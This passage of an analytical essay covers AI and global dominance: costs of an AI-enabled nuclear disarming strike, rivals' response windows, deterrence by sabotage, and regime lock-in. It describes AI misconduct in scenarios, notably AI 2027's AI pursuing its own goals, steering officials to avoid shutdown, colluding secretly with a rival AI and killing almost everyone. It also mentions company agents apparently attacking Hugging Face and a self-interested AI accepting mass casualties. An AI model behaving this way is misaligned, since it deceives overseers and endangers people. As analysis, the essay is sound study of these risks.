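Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has been infeasible because the equipment costs too much, and that AI could make the equipment cheap. The attacker would have to prevent or delay launch on warning, find and destroy nearly all the submarines and mobile launchers, and shoot down whatever survived. In his scenario, set in the mid-2030s, AI does most programming and routine office work and makes engineers far more productive, but it isn't necessarily superintelligent.

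His argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other pays to stop it. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the leader can't keep up, because the rival can always add missiles more cheaply. If AI cut the cost of the leader's interceptors to $100,000 each while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the leader could afford to keep up.

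Pimpale expects such savings because aerospace companies spend so much on skilled desk work. For example, a device that tells a satellite which way it is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. At two rocket companies whose accounts he examined, production made up 31 to 51% of spending, and the rest went on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that other work for free, total costs would fall to about a third to a half of their present level. A tenfold reduction would also require large savings in production. Pimpale thinks those are possible, because production also involves engineers and expensive components, but this part of his case is much less certain.

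The largest requirement is a fleet of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, roughly ten times the current number of Starlink satellites. They would hit missiles soon after launch, before the warheads were released. Most interceptors would be over the wrong part of the world at any given moment, so on Pimpale's figures it might take 10,000 to stop one missile and 100,000 to stop ten fired together from the same place. If a submarine fired 20, stopping them all would take 200,000.

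He estimates that 100,000 would cost about $20 billion. The table compares his assumptions with current launch prices and an inflation-adjusted 1988 estimate for a similar American project.

| Cost of 100,000 interceptors | Pimpale's assumptions | Current or past prices |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, at one tonne each | $10 billion ($100 per kg) | $160 billion ($1,600 per kg) |
| Manufacture | $10 billion ($100,000 each) | $88–147 billion ($0.88–1.47 million each) |
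| Total | $20 billion | $248–307 billion |

Even the higher total is less than half of what the United States spends on defence each year. But it leaves out replacements, the satellites and underwater drones for finding submarines, and the defences against warheads that get past the orbiting interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a much higher figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

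Pimpale estimates that a country could be ready two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. This is a qualitative judgement, partly because governments keep much of the relevant data secret. The schedule is demanding because launching the interceptors alone would take about 1,000 flights of a rocket that could lift 100 tonnes, and the leader would also have to design, test and build everything it launched. Pimpale is unsure whether AI can speed up military hardware enough, or whether so many people could coordinate a strike without a leak. He accepts that a clean disarming strike may never be fully reliable.

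Greater accuracy could also weaken a moral restraint. Pimpale thinks that a disarming strike using precise missiles with very small warheads might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. The lower death toll would make an attack easier for a government to contemplate, but it wouldn't make the attack more likely to succeed.

### Hiding is cheaper than finding

Lalwani and Winter-Levy agree that AI could help an attacker by combining faint sonar, satellite and magnetic signals that people would miss, or by searching years of satellite pictures for mobile launchers. But the attacker would have to find every submarine and launcher at the same time, and the defender has cheap ways to make that harder that don't require AI as good as the attacker's. It can play recordings of a submarine underwater, hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster.

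*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) points out that an attacker who finds a launcher must still pass on its location and get a weapon there, and the launcher may have moved by then. Horowitz also doubts that underwater drones will make the oceans transparent, so that submarines can no longer hide. The drones are small, have little power and can't easily communicate through water, and watching even the known narrow passages would take an enormous number of sensors.

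The attacker also faces the testing problem described earlier. A trial run against a rival's command network might look like the start of a war, and a model of the network would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of it, which the rival keeps among its most closely guarded secrets. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed complete certainty about the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. That claim would require certainty that China had not fooled the system.

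Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons are fairly simple machines. They aren't connected to a network, so nobody can hack them directly, although an attacker might interfere with the systems that transmit launch orders. Governments that felt threatened could let more people authorise a launch or build automatic systems for retaliation. Both measures would help preserve deterrence but make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

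Pimpale replies that an attacker with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent the next. This is plausible when the attacker only needs better software, since an improved program might learn to recognise dummy launchers within days. It is less plausible when the attacker needs new hardware, such as a new type of satellite to counter netting. AI can also help the defender. Horowitz notes that uncrewed submarines could stay at sea longer than crewed ones and so make a small nuclear power's second strike more reliable, though few governments would trust them with nuclear weapons.

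### Almost disarming a rival

Suppose a rival manages to launch 200 warheads, which Winter-Levy says a single submarine might carry. If the leader stops each one with 95% reliability, ten get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 200 is less than one in 28,000. To have a 90% chance that none arrives, the leader needs

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.9

where p is the chance that any one warhead gets through. The answer is about 0.05%, so the leader could afford to miss only about one warhead in 1,900.

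Several layers of defence would make this easier if they failed independently. Two layers that each stopped 95% of warheads would together let through 0.25%, and the chance that none of the 200 arrived would rise to about 61%. A third such layer would raise it above 97%. But layers that rely on the same satellites, or mistake the same decoy for a warhead, can fail together. The leader would not know how independent its layers were until it was attacked.

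Pimpale's orbiting interceptors would have fewer targets to hit, because they attack missiles while the warheads are still on board. If the 200 warheads were on 20 missiles, the leader would need to stop each missile about 99.5% of the time to have a 90% chance of stopping them all. Each missile it missed would let through ten warheads.

Existing defences fall far short of these standards. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success. If it fired four at each of 11 incoming warheads, and each interceptor succeeded or failed independently of the others, it would have about a 63% chance of stopping all 11.

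Strategists disagree about how much a partial success would achieve. Most academics who study deterrence think that destroying 90% of Russia's arsenal would achieve little, since the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. Supporters of *damage limitation*, long a part of American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school that holds that even a vulnerable nuclear arsenal is a strong deterrent.

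The answer also depends on who is attacking. A democracy might refuse to risk one city even for a large gain, while a dictator who expected to rule the world might risk several. In a discussion of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, one reader suggested that an AI acting for itself might accept the loss of 99% of its own side, because surviving copies could rebuild. The author agreed that an actor with less to lose would be willing to strike with a smaller advantage. But the copies could rebuild only if enough chips, electricity and robots also survived. A nuclear war early in an industrial build-up, when the AI still depended on people and a few large factories, could leave it without the hardware to run its backups.

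### Time to prepare

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends critically on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. If AI went from below human level to far above it in weeks or months, a leader might gain a temporary opportunity to strike. He and Lalwani take this possibility seriously, though they expect testing, military planning and political approval to take much longer than the technical breakthrough.

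Nuclear powers can adapt quickly. The Pentagon estimates that China nearly tripled its arsenal in five years, from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. Five years is the upper end of Pimpale's estimate of how long it would take to prepare a disarming strike. Extra warheads give the attacker more targets to hit and increase the number of interceptors it needs, though they don't help if the attacker destroys them all on the ground.

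Pimpale thinks the defender could delay a leader this way but couldn't keep up indefinitely. As AI made the leader's weapons cheaper, each extra silo would cost the defender more to build than it would cost the leader to counter. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that deterrence mainly gives a state time to improve its AI and find new ways to protect its weapons. A state without comparable AI can't make good use of that time and eventually loses its independence.

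This argument is stronger for some rivals than for others. The essay's author thinks the United States probably couldn't remove China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry. Russia has a much larger arsenal than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, and might fall too far behind to maintain its position. The smaller nuclear powers are easier targets because they have fewer weapons and depend more on other countries. North Korea, for instance, relies on China for coal and food.

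The prediction about Russia assumes the country can't get good AI from anyone else. Pimpale expects Russia to use open-weight models several years behind the best models. But open-weight models are now only about four months behind on Epoch AI's general index, so Russia's lag could be much shorter if companies keep releasing them and Russia can get enough chips. China would also have a strong reason to help, since a successful American strike on Russia would leave China more exposed. The argument is most convincing for a country that has lost access to both chips and advanced models for many years.

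### Getting around deterrence

A leader might avoid nuclear retaliation by never attacking. If its economy outgrew everyone else's, it could put pressure on nuclear-armed rivals until their governments collapsed or agreed to its terms. But economic pressure can help bring down a government without giving anyone control of its successor. The Soviet Union collapsed politically despite its enormous arsenal, but Russia inherited the weapons and remained independent, even when its economy was in ruins in the 1990s.

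The leader could also make a series of demands, each too small to seem worth a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives the example of an American campaign for Taiwan's independence, in which the United States would gradually build overwhelming conventional forces and persuade China's elite that a war was unwinnable. This is risky because nobody can tell in advance which demand will trigger retaliation. A rival's ruler might endure great losses calmly and then react violently to a minor insult.

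AI might make this less dangerous by predicting how foreign leaders would react, or by persuading them to give way. The essay predicts that highly persuasive AI will work well on people without AI help. Foreign leaders with their own AI advisers should be harder to manipulate, since they would trust those advisers more and could ask them to check the leading actor's claims. This protection fails if the leading actor secretly controls the advisers.

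An actor that captured a government from within would not need to destroy its weapons, because the captured government would never order retaliation. A coup aided by loyal AI, as described earlier, could in principle do this. But it would have to succeed in every nuclear-armed country that might resist, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. If an actor controlled one of them and had an independent 50% chance of capturing each of the other eight, its chance of capturing them all would be 1 in 256. Each failure would also warn the remaining governments, and submarine commanders might not obey a government they thought illegitimate.

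Nuclear threats are credible when a state's survival is at risk, but much less so in disputes over other countries. American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, for example. Goldstein and Salib argue that a country with a monopoly on AGI could therefore win wars against states without nuclear weapons, as long as it left its nuclear rivals' homelands alone. They doubt that if China had this monopoly, the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

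A leader might therefore dominate most of the world while a few nuclear-armed states remained independent. But the leader wouldn't be a singleton in Bostrom's sense as long as one of those states could destroy it.

### Evidence and secrecy

Outsiders will be able to check some of Pimpale's argument easily. Launch prices near $100 per kilogram and mass-produced interceptors at around $100,000 each would support his cost estimate. The most useful test of missile defence would be a large salvo with realistic decoys, following an attack plan the defenders hadn't seen. His case would be considerably weaker if costs stayed high and decoys kept fooling the interceptors despite much better AI.

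Nobody outside government can check the claims about submarines in the same way. The best evidence would be whether a navy could follow all of a major rival's missile submarines for months without losing track of any. A navy that could do this would have good reason to hide it, since the rival would otherwise change its routes or fit quieter machinery. Governments also conceal their own weaknesses. In 1983, a secret American study found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

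Horowitz concludes that there isn't yet enough evidence to say how AI will affect nuclear stability. Governments may act long before that evidence exists. If they fear losing their ability to retaliate, Pimpale and Winter-Levy expect them to build more weapons and control those weapons in riskier ways, even if a disarming strike would have failed.

The two kinds of preparation would also give rivals very different amounts of warning. Astronomers and foreign militaries would notice tens of thousands of new objects in orbit, even if the leader lied about their purpose. But rivals would see no change if a better AI model let a navy find submarines in data it already collected.

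## How the mix of means sets the length of the transition and the time rivals have

How much warning rivals get can matter more than how long a takeover lasts. Rivals who discover a ten-year bid for dominance in its last month are worse off than rivals who discover a one-year bid in its first week. The transition period and the response window are therefore separate quantities, linked by a simple formula:

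response window = P − D − R

P is the time of the point of no return, D is the time at which rivals detect the bid, and R is how long they then need to choose and carry out a response. If the clock starts when the actor gains a sufficient AI lead, P is also the length of the transition period. A positive window is spare time, which rivals could use to negotiate first or to try again if their first response failed. A negative window means their response would come too late.

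### Four invented cases

The four cases below are inventions that show how the formula works. All times are in months.

| Route | Point of no return (P) | Detection (D) | Decide and act (R) | Response window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly digital | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Mixed | 36 | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Mixed, with hidden construction and slowed rivals | 36 | 21 | 12 | 3 |
| Economic growth | 120 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

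In the mainly digital case, rivals are not ready to respond until six weeks after they have lost. No cyber attack has come close to such a victory, but this delay shows why a route that requires no construction would be so dangerous if it worked.

Physical work lengthens the transition, which takes three years in both mixed cases because the factories take equally long to build. An actor might use AI to disguise robot factories as ordinary ones, which delays detection by nine months in this example. It might also disrupt its rivals' communications and encourage disagreements among them, so that they take a year to respond instead of six months. Together these digital measures cut the window from 18 months to three months.

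Rivals have by far the most time in the economic case, even though they take two years to recognise the problem and two more to act. But having more time doesn't guarantee an effective response. In RAND's simulations, even the strongest late intervention averted only about 12% of the hundredfold gaps that came from self-reinforcing AI progress.

When the window is short, its length is very sensitive to changes in timing. In the case with hidden construction, a 25% delay in building the factories would move the point of no return from month 36 to month 45 and lengthen the window from 3 months to 12. If the factories were on time but rivals detected them four months later, the window would be −1 month, meaning rivals would be a month too late. Nobody could predict construction, detection and political decisions to within a few months over three years, so neither the actor nor its rivals would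 know whether the rivals still had time to respond.

The three quantities also affect one another. Secrecy usually slows construction, so it shortens the window only if it delays detection by more than it delays the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. If an ordinary one takes 15 months, which is RAND's fastest case, building underground would add 30 to 60 months. The leader would then have to delay detection by more than that to leave rivals less time.

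*My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes two kinds of bottleneck that sceptics expect. One kind, such as a shortage of computing power, slows AI progress. The other, such as regulation or the time it takes to build a factory, slows the effect of AI on the economy. If only the second kind mattered, a leader might have much better AI than anyone else for years while it waited for its factories. During those years, it would have the most to gain from deception and sabotage, and the best AI to carry them out.

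### AI 2027, stage by stage

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known published timeline of such a transition. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, and in the first, the race continues.

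| Date | OpenBrain's AI | China's position | Physical means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Makes research 50% faster | About six months behind | Both countries build larger data centres |
| February 2027 | Makes research three times as fast | Steals the model | Both countries move forces around Taiwan |
| August 2027 | Makes research 25 times as fast | Two months behind | The Pentagon plans possible strikes on Chinese data centres |
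| December 2027 | Superintelligence | About three months behind | No robot economy yet |
| End of 2028 | Far beyond people in every field | Its AI has a secret pact with OpenBrain's | Factories make a million robots a month |
| Mid-2030 | Has merged with its Chinese rival | No independent power left | The merged AI kills almost everyone |

The research figures cover progress in algorithms only, and computing power grows at its normal speed.

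In the AI 2027 scenario, people probably lose their last real chance of control in December 2027, a year before factories reach a million robots a month. By then OpenBrain's AI has goals of its own, and it gains influence by giving excellent advice to officials who already command the police, the army and the power stations. People could still switch the AI off at that point, so it avoids an open coup, but by mid-2028 the authorities almost always do what it recommends. People can therefore lose the political ability to respond while they still have the physical means.

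The formula gives a rough idea of how little time China has. In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that writes code better and faster than any person. If the transition starts then, it lasts about nine months. By August, China knows what that model can do and has seen the plans for the next one, so it has four months left. If it needed two months to prepare an attack, its window would be two months. China chooses diplomacy instead, and in November it offers unprecedented concessions for a pause. The American president turns them down because he thinks he is winning.

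The American and Chinese AIs agree in 2029 to replace themselves with a single successor, and neither country becomes a singleton. Both governments accept the successor because they believe it will serve them. The robots matter most at this stage because they let the successor operate without people.

In the *AI 2027* ending where OpenBrain slows down, the company shuts off the suspicious model and loses its lead. The American government then makes the other leading companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. China sees that it will fall behind, and in December 2027 it considers going to war unless it gets a mutual slowdown. It has about seven months before its own AI secretly bargains away its interests in a deal with the American AI in July 2028.

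Physical means matter earlier in this ending. In February 2028, OpenBrain begins converting a tenth of America's car factories, enough to make perhaps 100,000 robots a month, and the armed forces get the first ones. The planned rate for the middle of that year is a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière thought 5 to 10 million humanoids a year was plausible by the end of 2030, so the scenario is more than two years faster, although its total also includes vehicles and factory equipment. Slower factories would give China more time in this ending, but they would have much less effect on when people lose control in the race ending, because the AI hardly needs robots until later.

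The scenario put China six months behind in mid-2026, close to the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. That was a good forecast, but it does little to support the scenario's predictions for 2027, which depend on AI speeding up its own development far more than anyone has yet seen.

In notes added after publication, the team says that 2027 was its single most likely year for AGI and that its median estimates were somewhat later. An update in July 2025 pushed the median date for the superhuman coder back by another year and a half. In *AI 2040*, which the same team at the AI Futures Project published in 2026, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't intervened.

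A later start gives governments longer to prepare, but the time rivals have to respond depends on the gaps between the stages. The team thought the progress it described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. If that factor applied to every stage, China's four months would become 20 months at the slower pace or less than four weeks at the faster one. This uncertainty matters more to the rivals than the later start.

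Few other forecasts are as precise about timing. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike would take two to five years to prepare, which would make that route about as long as the mixed cases. CFG's *The future of AI* describes five scenarios that range from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion.

### What rivals could see

Large data centres are hard to hide. OpenBrain's computers draw up to 6 gigawatts in 2026, about as much as six large nuclear reactors produce. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their power lines. Advanced chips come from a few suppliers, so a sudden rise in purchases would be difficult to conceal. A large number of rocket launches would also be difficult to conceal.

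Rivals may know what someone is building without knowing why, because the same data centre can be used to run a chatbot or to design weapons. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could pass off weapons in orbit as space data centres. Foreign governments would then detect the satellites at once but recognise the bid for dominance much later, if at all.

Software progress is even harder for outsiders to see, because a company might double the speed of its research without buying any chips. In *AI 2027*, China learns about OpenBrain's unreleased models from spies in the company, and the American government catches the last of these spies in August 2027, when China most needs the information.

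Sudden secrecy can alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. An AI company that stopped releasing models while its data centres ran at full power might prompt a similar suspicion. But secrecy can also have innocent reasons. When the American government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, a foreign government could not easily tell whether national security was the only reason.

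OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. That would be fast enough in a three-year transition and perhaps even in a three-month one. But Hugging Face could report a break-in, and when a company secretly improves its own AI, there is no victim to raise the alarm. The incident is therefore encouraging about how quickly attacks can be traced, but it is very weak evidence that rivals would discover a hidden lead in time.

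### What rivals could do

Rivals could try to catch up, deny the leader supplies, form an alliance, negotiate, sabotage the project or threaten force. Some of these options take much longer than others.

Catching up is the least provocative option for a rival, but it is slow without enough chips. In *AI 2027*, China narrows the gap by stealing OpenBrain's model, and the active part of the theft takes less than two hours. Six months later, DeepCent still makes progress at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power, so the gap widens again.

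Denying supplies works only against an actor that still needs them. In the scenario, China's leaders consider blockading or invading Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of American AI chips. Losing that supply would hurt a leading actor that planned three years of construction, but one three months from victory could ignore the loss because it could keep using the chips it already owned.

An alliance has more to offer than a single country, but its members also have more to argue about. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which European leaders demand a pause in October 2027, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, but have no means of enforcing it. A coalition that included the makers of essential chip equipment would have more influence, but its members would first have to agree to give up their sales.

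A negotiated limit on AI could do more than any of these, because it would delay the point of no return and make cheating easier to detect. The American-Chinese deal in *AI 2040* would do both. Thomas Larsen, who worked on it, told Axios that developing superintelligence might take a decade or so under the deal, "as opposed to just a single year".

Such a deal depends on verification. The simplest method in *AI 2027* is for both sides to switch off their AI chips and let inspectors check, but both would then lose everything useful the chips could do. Another is to fit the chips with tamper-resistant devices that report how the chips are used. Each side would still expect the other to hide a few computers. A hidden site with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research at only about 5% of the former speed, so cheating would take time to give an advantage.

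*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* similarly estimates that, in the 2040 scenario, even a well-prepared secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If its progress were limited entirely by computing power, it would need two and a half years to do what one of those laboratories did in a month. That would give inspectors plenty of time, unless the project found a method that required far fewer chips.

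In September 2026, the presidents of the United States and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). Their governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. A working channel could save time if an AI system escaped and both governments wanted to stop it. It would be much less useful if one government were trying to dominate the other, since that government would have no reason to report what it was doing. The agreements also aren't evidence that either country could detect a bid for dominance quickly or respond to one.

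### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If talks fail and there is no time to catch up, rivals are left with sabotage and force. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this threat could prevent a bid for dominance. They call the idea *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it is finished, and because each state knows this, none makes the attempt.

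Rivals would have reason to act whether or not they expected the project to succeed. A state that built a superintelligence and controlled it could threaten their survival, and so could a superintelligence that escaped its control. MAIM has an escalation ladder, on which each step is more serious than the last:

1. Spying on the project
2. Secret sabotage, such as spoiling the training of a model
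3. Open cyber attacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them
4. Physical attacks on those sites
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, because data centres above ground can't survive a hypersonic missile attack. Underground ones would cost far more, and rivals could sabotage them during the extra years of construction.

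MAIM keeps the window open by making D and R small. Spies and inspectors would detect a dangerous project early, and rivals could respond almost at once because they would already have prepared their attacks. They could also gain time by slowing a project without stopping it. If a leader has 12 months of work left and sabotage cuts its speed by 40%, the work takes 20 months.

The plan needs good intelligence, which would be harder to get as the race became more serious and companies improved their security. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies is easy at present. They also think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a site and report only whether it was breaking the rules. Inspections would help if states agreed to them early, because a leader that had already shut out foreign spies would have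 less reason to let inspectors in.

States would also have to decide how much progress to tolerate. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI research that runs entirely without people, which they distinguish from research in which AI assists people. That distinction might be hard to apply in practice. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research speed-up rises from 1.5 times to 3, then 4, 10, 25 and 50 in less than two years, with people contributing less at each stage. A rival that attacked at 3 would seem to be overreacting, but by 50 it would probably be too late. States could agree on a threshold in advance, or leave it vague to discourage anyone from approaching it. A vague threshold might deter a cautious leader, but a bold leader could cross it by accident.

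Even a well-timed attack might not stop the project, because the leader could keep copies of its model elsewhere and spread its computing over many sites. MAIM includes large attacks on many data centres, but only as the most severe step of escalation, where they could start a major war. Its supporters can fairly answer that an attack doesn't need to destroy every copy, because a few small hidden sites would be much slower than the large ones they replaced.

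*AI 2027* raises a more serious difficulty for MAIM, which depends on cyber sabotage working for the side that is behind. After the theft in February 2027, America's cyber attacks on DeepCent do little damage, because China has cut its main site off from outside networks. A year later, in the slowdown ending, similar attacks slow China by 40%, because the United States now has better AI. Cyber sabotage therefore works best for the side that is ahead, since the side that is behind has to break through defences designed by better AI than its own.

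This is only a scenario, and a follower might do better in reality, for instance by recruiting an employee. But if cyber sabotage failed, the follower would have to rely on physical attacks, which carry a much higher risk of escalation. Chinese missiles landing on American data centres would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build data centres far from cities, and to make the escalation ladder so widely understood that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger one. Remote sites would save lives, but they wouldn't stop the victim from hitting the attacker's data centres in return, and neither side could be sure that the exchange would end there.

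MAIM is most believable against a large project that takes years to build, because rivals can watch it grow and choose a limited response. If an actor instead gained a sudden software lead in existing data centres, rivals might have a few weeks to recognise the danger, and the only attack fast enough might also be the most likely to start a war.

### How a closing window can cause a war

Rivals might even attack a leader that had no intention of dominating them. Suppose a state gives its independence a value of 1 and the loss of it a value of 0. It thinks there is a probability q that the leader will eventually dominate it, so waiting is worth 1 − q. An attack would preserve its independence with probability s, and the war would cost c. If a failed attack meant losing its independence, attacking would look better than waiting when

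q > 1 − s + c

Suppose war would reduce the state's payoff by 0.2, and an attack has an 80% chance of success today but only a 30% chance in six months, when the leader will have better defences. The state would attack today if q was above 0.4, but in six months only if q was above 0.9. A state that put q at 0.6 would therefore attack now, even though it thought there was a 40% chance that the leader would leave it alone. It would prefer to wait and learn more about what the leader would do, but by then an attack would probably fail.

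The example also shows a tension in MAIM. If AI projects are easy to sabotage, a bid for dominance becomes less attractive but a preventive attack becomes more attractive. Two countries with vulnerable projects might each be reluctant to race but tempted to strike first.

Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 shows how denying supplies can create this kind of pressure. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands had cut off most of Japan's oil that summer. Japan's reserves would last two years at most, and its leaders went to war in December partly because they expected their position to get worse every month. Tight restrictions on AI chips could give China a similar reason to act over Taiwan before falling further behind.

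States don't always strike, however. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and both rivals built arsenals that could threaten American cities but could not be used to replace the American government from within. These cases show that leaders can accept a serious new danger, but they might act differently if they expected their country to lose its independence altogether.

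Leaders' expectations may matter as much as what AI can do. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* points out that if everyone foresaw the United States reaching superintelligence three months before China, China might have to choose between submitting and doing something drastic, such as attacking American data centres. In the best case, the same prospect would push both countries into a deal. Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including Vice President Vance, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A government that accepted its timetable could believe it had little time left to act, even if the real transition would take ten years.

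A leader could reduce the danger by convincing its rivals that it wouldn't use its advantage against them, which would lower q. A promise that nobody could later enforce would achieve little. Inspections or shared control would be more convincing, but rivals would trust them only while they could still respond to a violation. The leader would therefore have to offer these measures early, when it was less sure of winning and had more to lose by giving rivals access or a share of control.

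## What would make dominance last

A leader that passed the point of no return would be safe from the rivals it had beaten, but it could still lose power to its generals, heirs or subjects. To remain a singleton, it would have to prevent revolts, succession crises and splits, keep its aims from drifting, and stop new rivals from appearing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* points out that a country could win the AI race and still become unstable at home.

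### How small the yearly risk must be

If a regime has the same chance p of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A regime with a 1% risk of falling from power each year has about a 37% chance of surviving a century. At a yearly risk of 0.01%, that chance is about 99%, though the regime would still probably fall within 10,000 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in ten million.

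The risks from separate threats also add up. Suppose a regime faces five threats, each with a 0.2% chance of ending it in any year, for a total of about 1%. If AI removed four of the five, the regime's chance of surviving a century would rise from 37% to 82%, but its chance of surviving a thousand years would still be about 14%. A regime that wanted to last for millennia would have to deal with every serious threat, including any it hadn't thought of.

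### How earlier regimes fell

A revolt becomes most dangerous when soldiers and police join it. In early 1917, the tsar's troops in Petrograd stopped firing on protesters and joined them, and he abdicated within days. Ludwig von Mises, quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan (2008), argued that any politician, even an autocrat, will fail if he antagonises public opinion.

North Korea suggests otherwise. *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* recounts that observers predicted the regime's collapse when Russian aid stopped, when Kim Jong-il succeeded his father in 1994, and after a famine killed more than a million people in 1996–97. In 1997, a team of experts from inside and outside the American government predicted that it would fall within five years. The Kim family still rules, and it survived these crises without advanced AI.

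Successions have changed even very repressive regimes. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China moved towards a market economy after Mao. In highlights from his essay on the threat of a totalitarian world order (Econlib, 2005), Caplan discusses these cases and asks whether such regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* (Econlib), he suggests that revolutions bring bloodthirsty, risk-taking true believers to power, so there is little hope of improvement until the founding generation dies.

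Old age matters less for ordinary dictators. According to an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age, so most must lose power in some other way. Caplan could still be right about totalitarian rulers, who may have suppressed the threats that bring down ordinary dictators.

Empires also split. The Mongols ruled about 20% of the world's land and 30% of its people, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. After the Great Khan Möngke died in 1259, two of his brothers fought over the throne, and the empire broke into separate states.

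An institution can survive and still drift from its original aims. The Soviet Communist Party chose Mikhail Gorbachev as its leader, and his reforms helped end its rule. New technology can also spread new values, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism challenge the Catholic Church.

Finally, outsiders can overthrow a regime or force it to change. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spaniards and their local allies destroyed it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but started to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

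Caplan argues that outside competition makes succession harder for totalitarian states. They have to raise successors who believe in the system. But to keep up with rivals, they also have to let these successors see how people live elsewhere, which can destroy their belief. A world government would have no rivals. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and he considers anything that helps to solve the succession problem the main technological danger.

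### The argument that AI could remove these threats

Bostrom made a brief version of the argument in 2005. He wrote that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. He didn't explain how such a system would stay faithful to its original purpose.

This question belongs to the study of *lock-in*. A feature of the world is locked in when there is much less uncertainty than before about how it will turn out in the long run. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called his own main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman later provided a much fuller argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, which they wrote in 2022 and Forethought released in 2023. It assumes AI that can do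 any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and has six steps:

1. An institution stores its goals in digital minds that can judge situations no written rule foresaw. This assumes that such minds can capture the goals well enough.
2. It keeps copies in many places and repairs any that change. This assumes that no disaster or attack destroys or alters most copies at once.
3. It builds AI workers that pursue the stored goals. This assumes that somebody has solved the *alignment problem*, the problem of making AI do what its designers intend.
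4. It tests the workers, resets them often and has other AI systems supervise them. This assumes that the supervisors can recognise a change in a worker's goals.
5. The workers take over every essential job, so no human can bring the institution down by refusing to obey.
6. The institution watches everyone else and stops any serious threat. This assumes that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance.

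If the argument works, the institution would avoid all the threats that ended earlier regimes. Its AI workers don't age or change sides, their supervisors catch drift, and no outsider is strong enough to interfere. But because the argument assumes that outsiders are already too weak, it can't show that anyone could win dominance in the first place. Finnveden and his colleagues also claim only that such an institution is feasible, and leave open how likely anyone is to build one.

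The mathematics behind the second step is well understood. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a record, and each has an independent 1% chance of changing between checks. A majority vote gives the wrong answer only if at least two copies have changed in the same way, and the chance of that is at most 0.03%. With five copies, the chance falls to about 0.001%.

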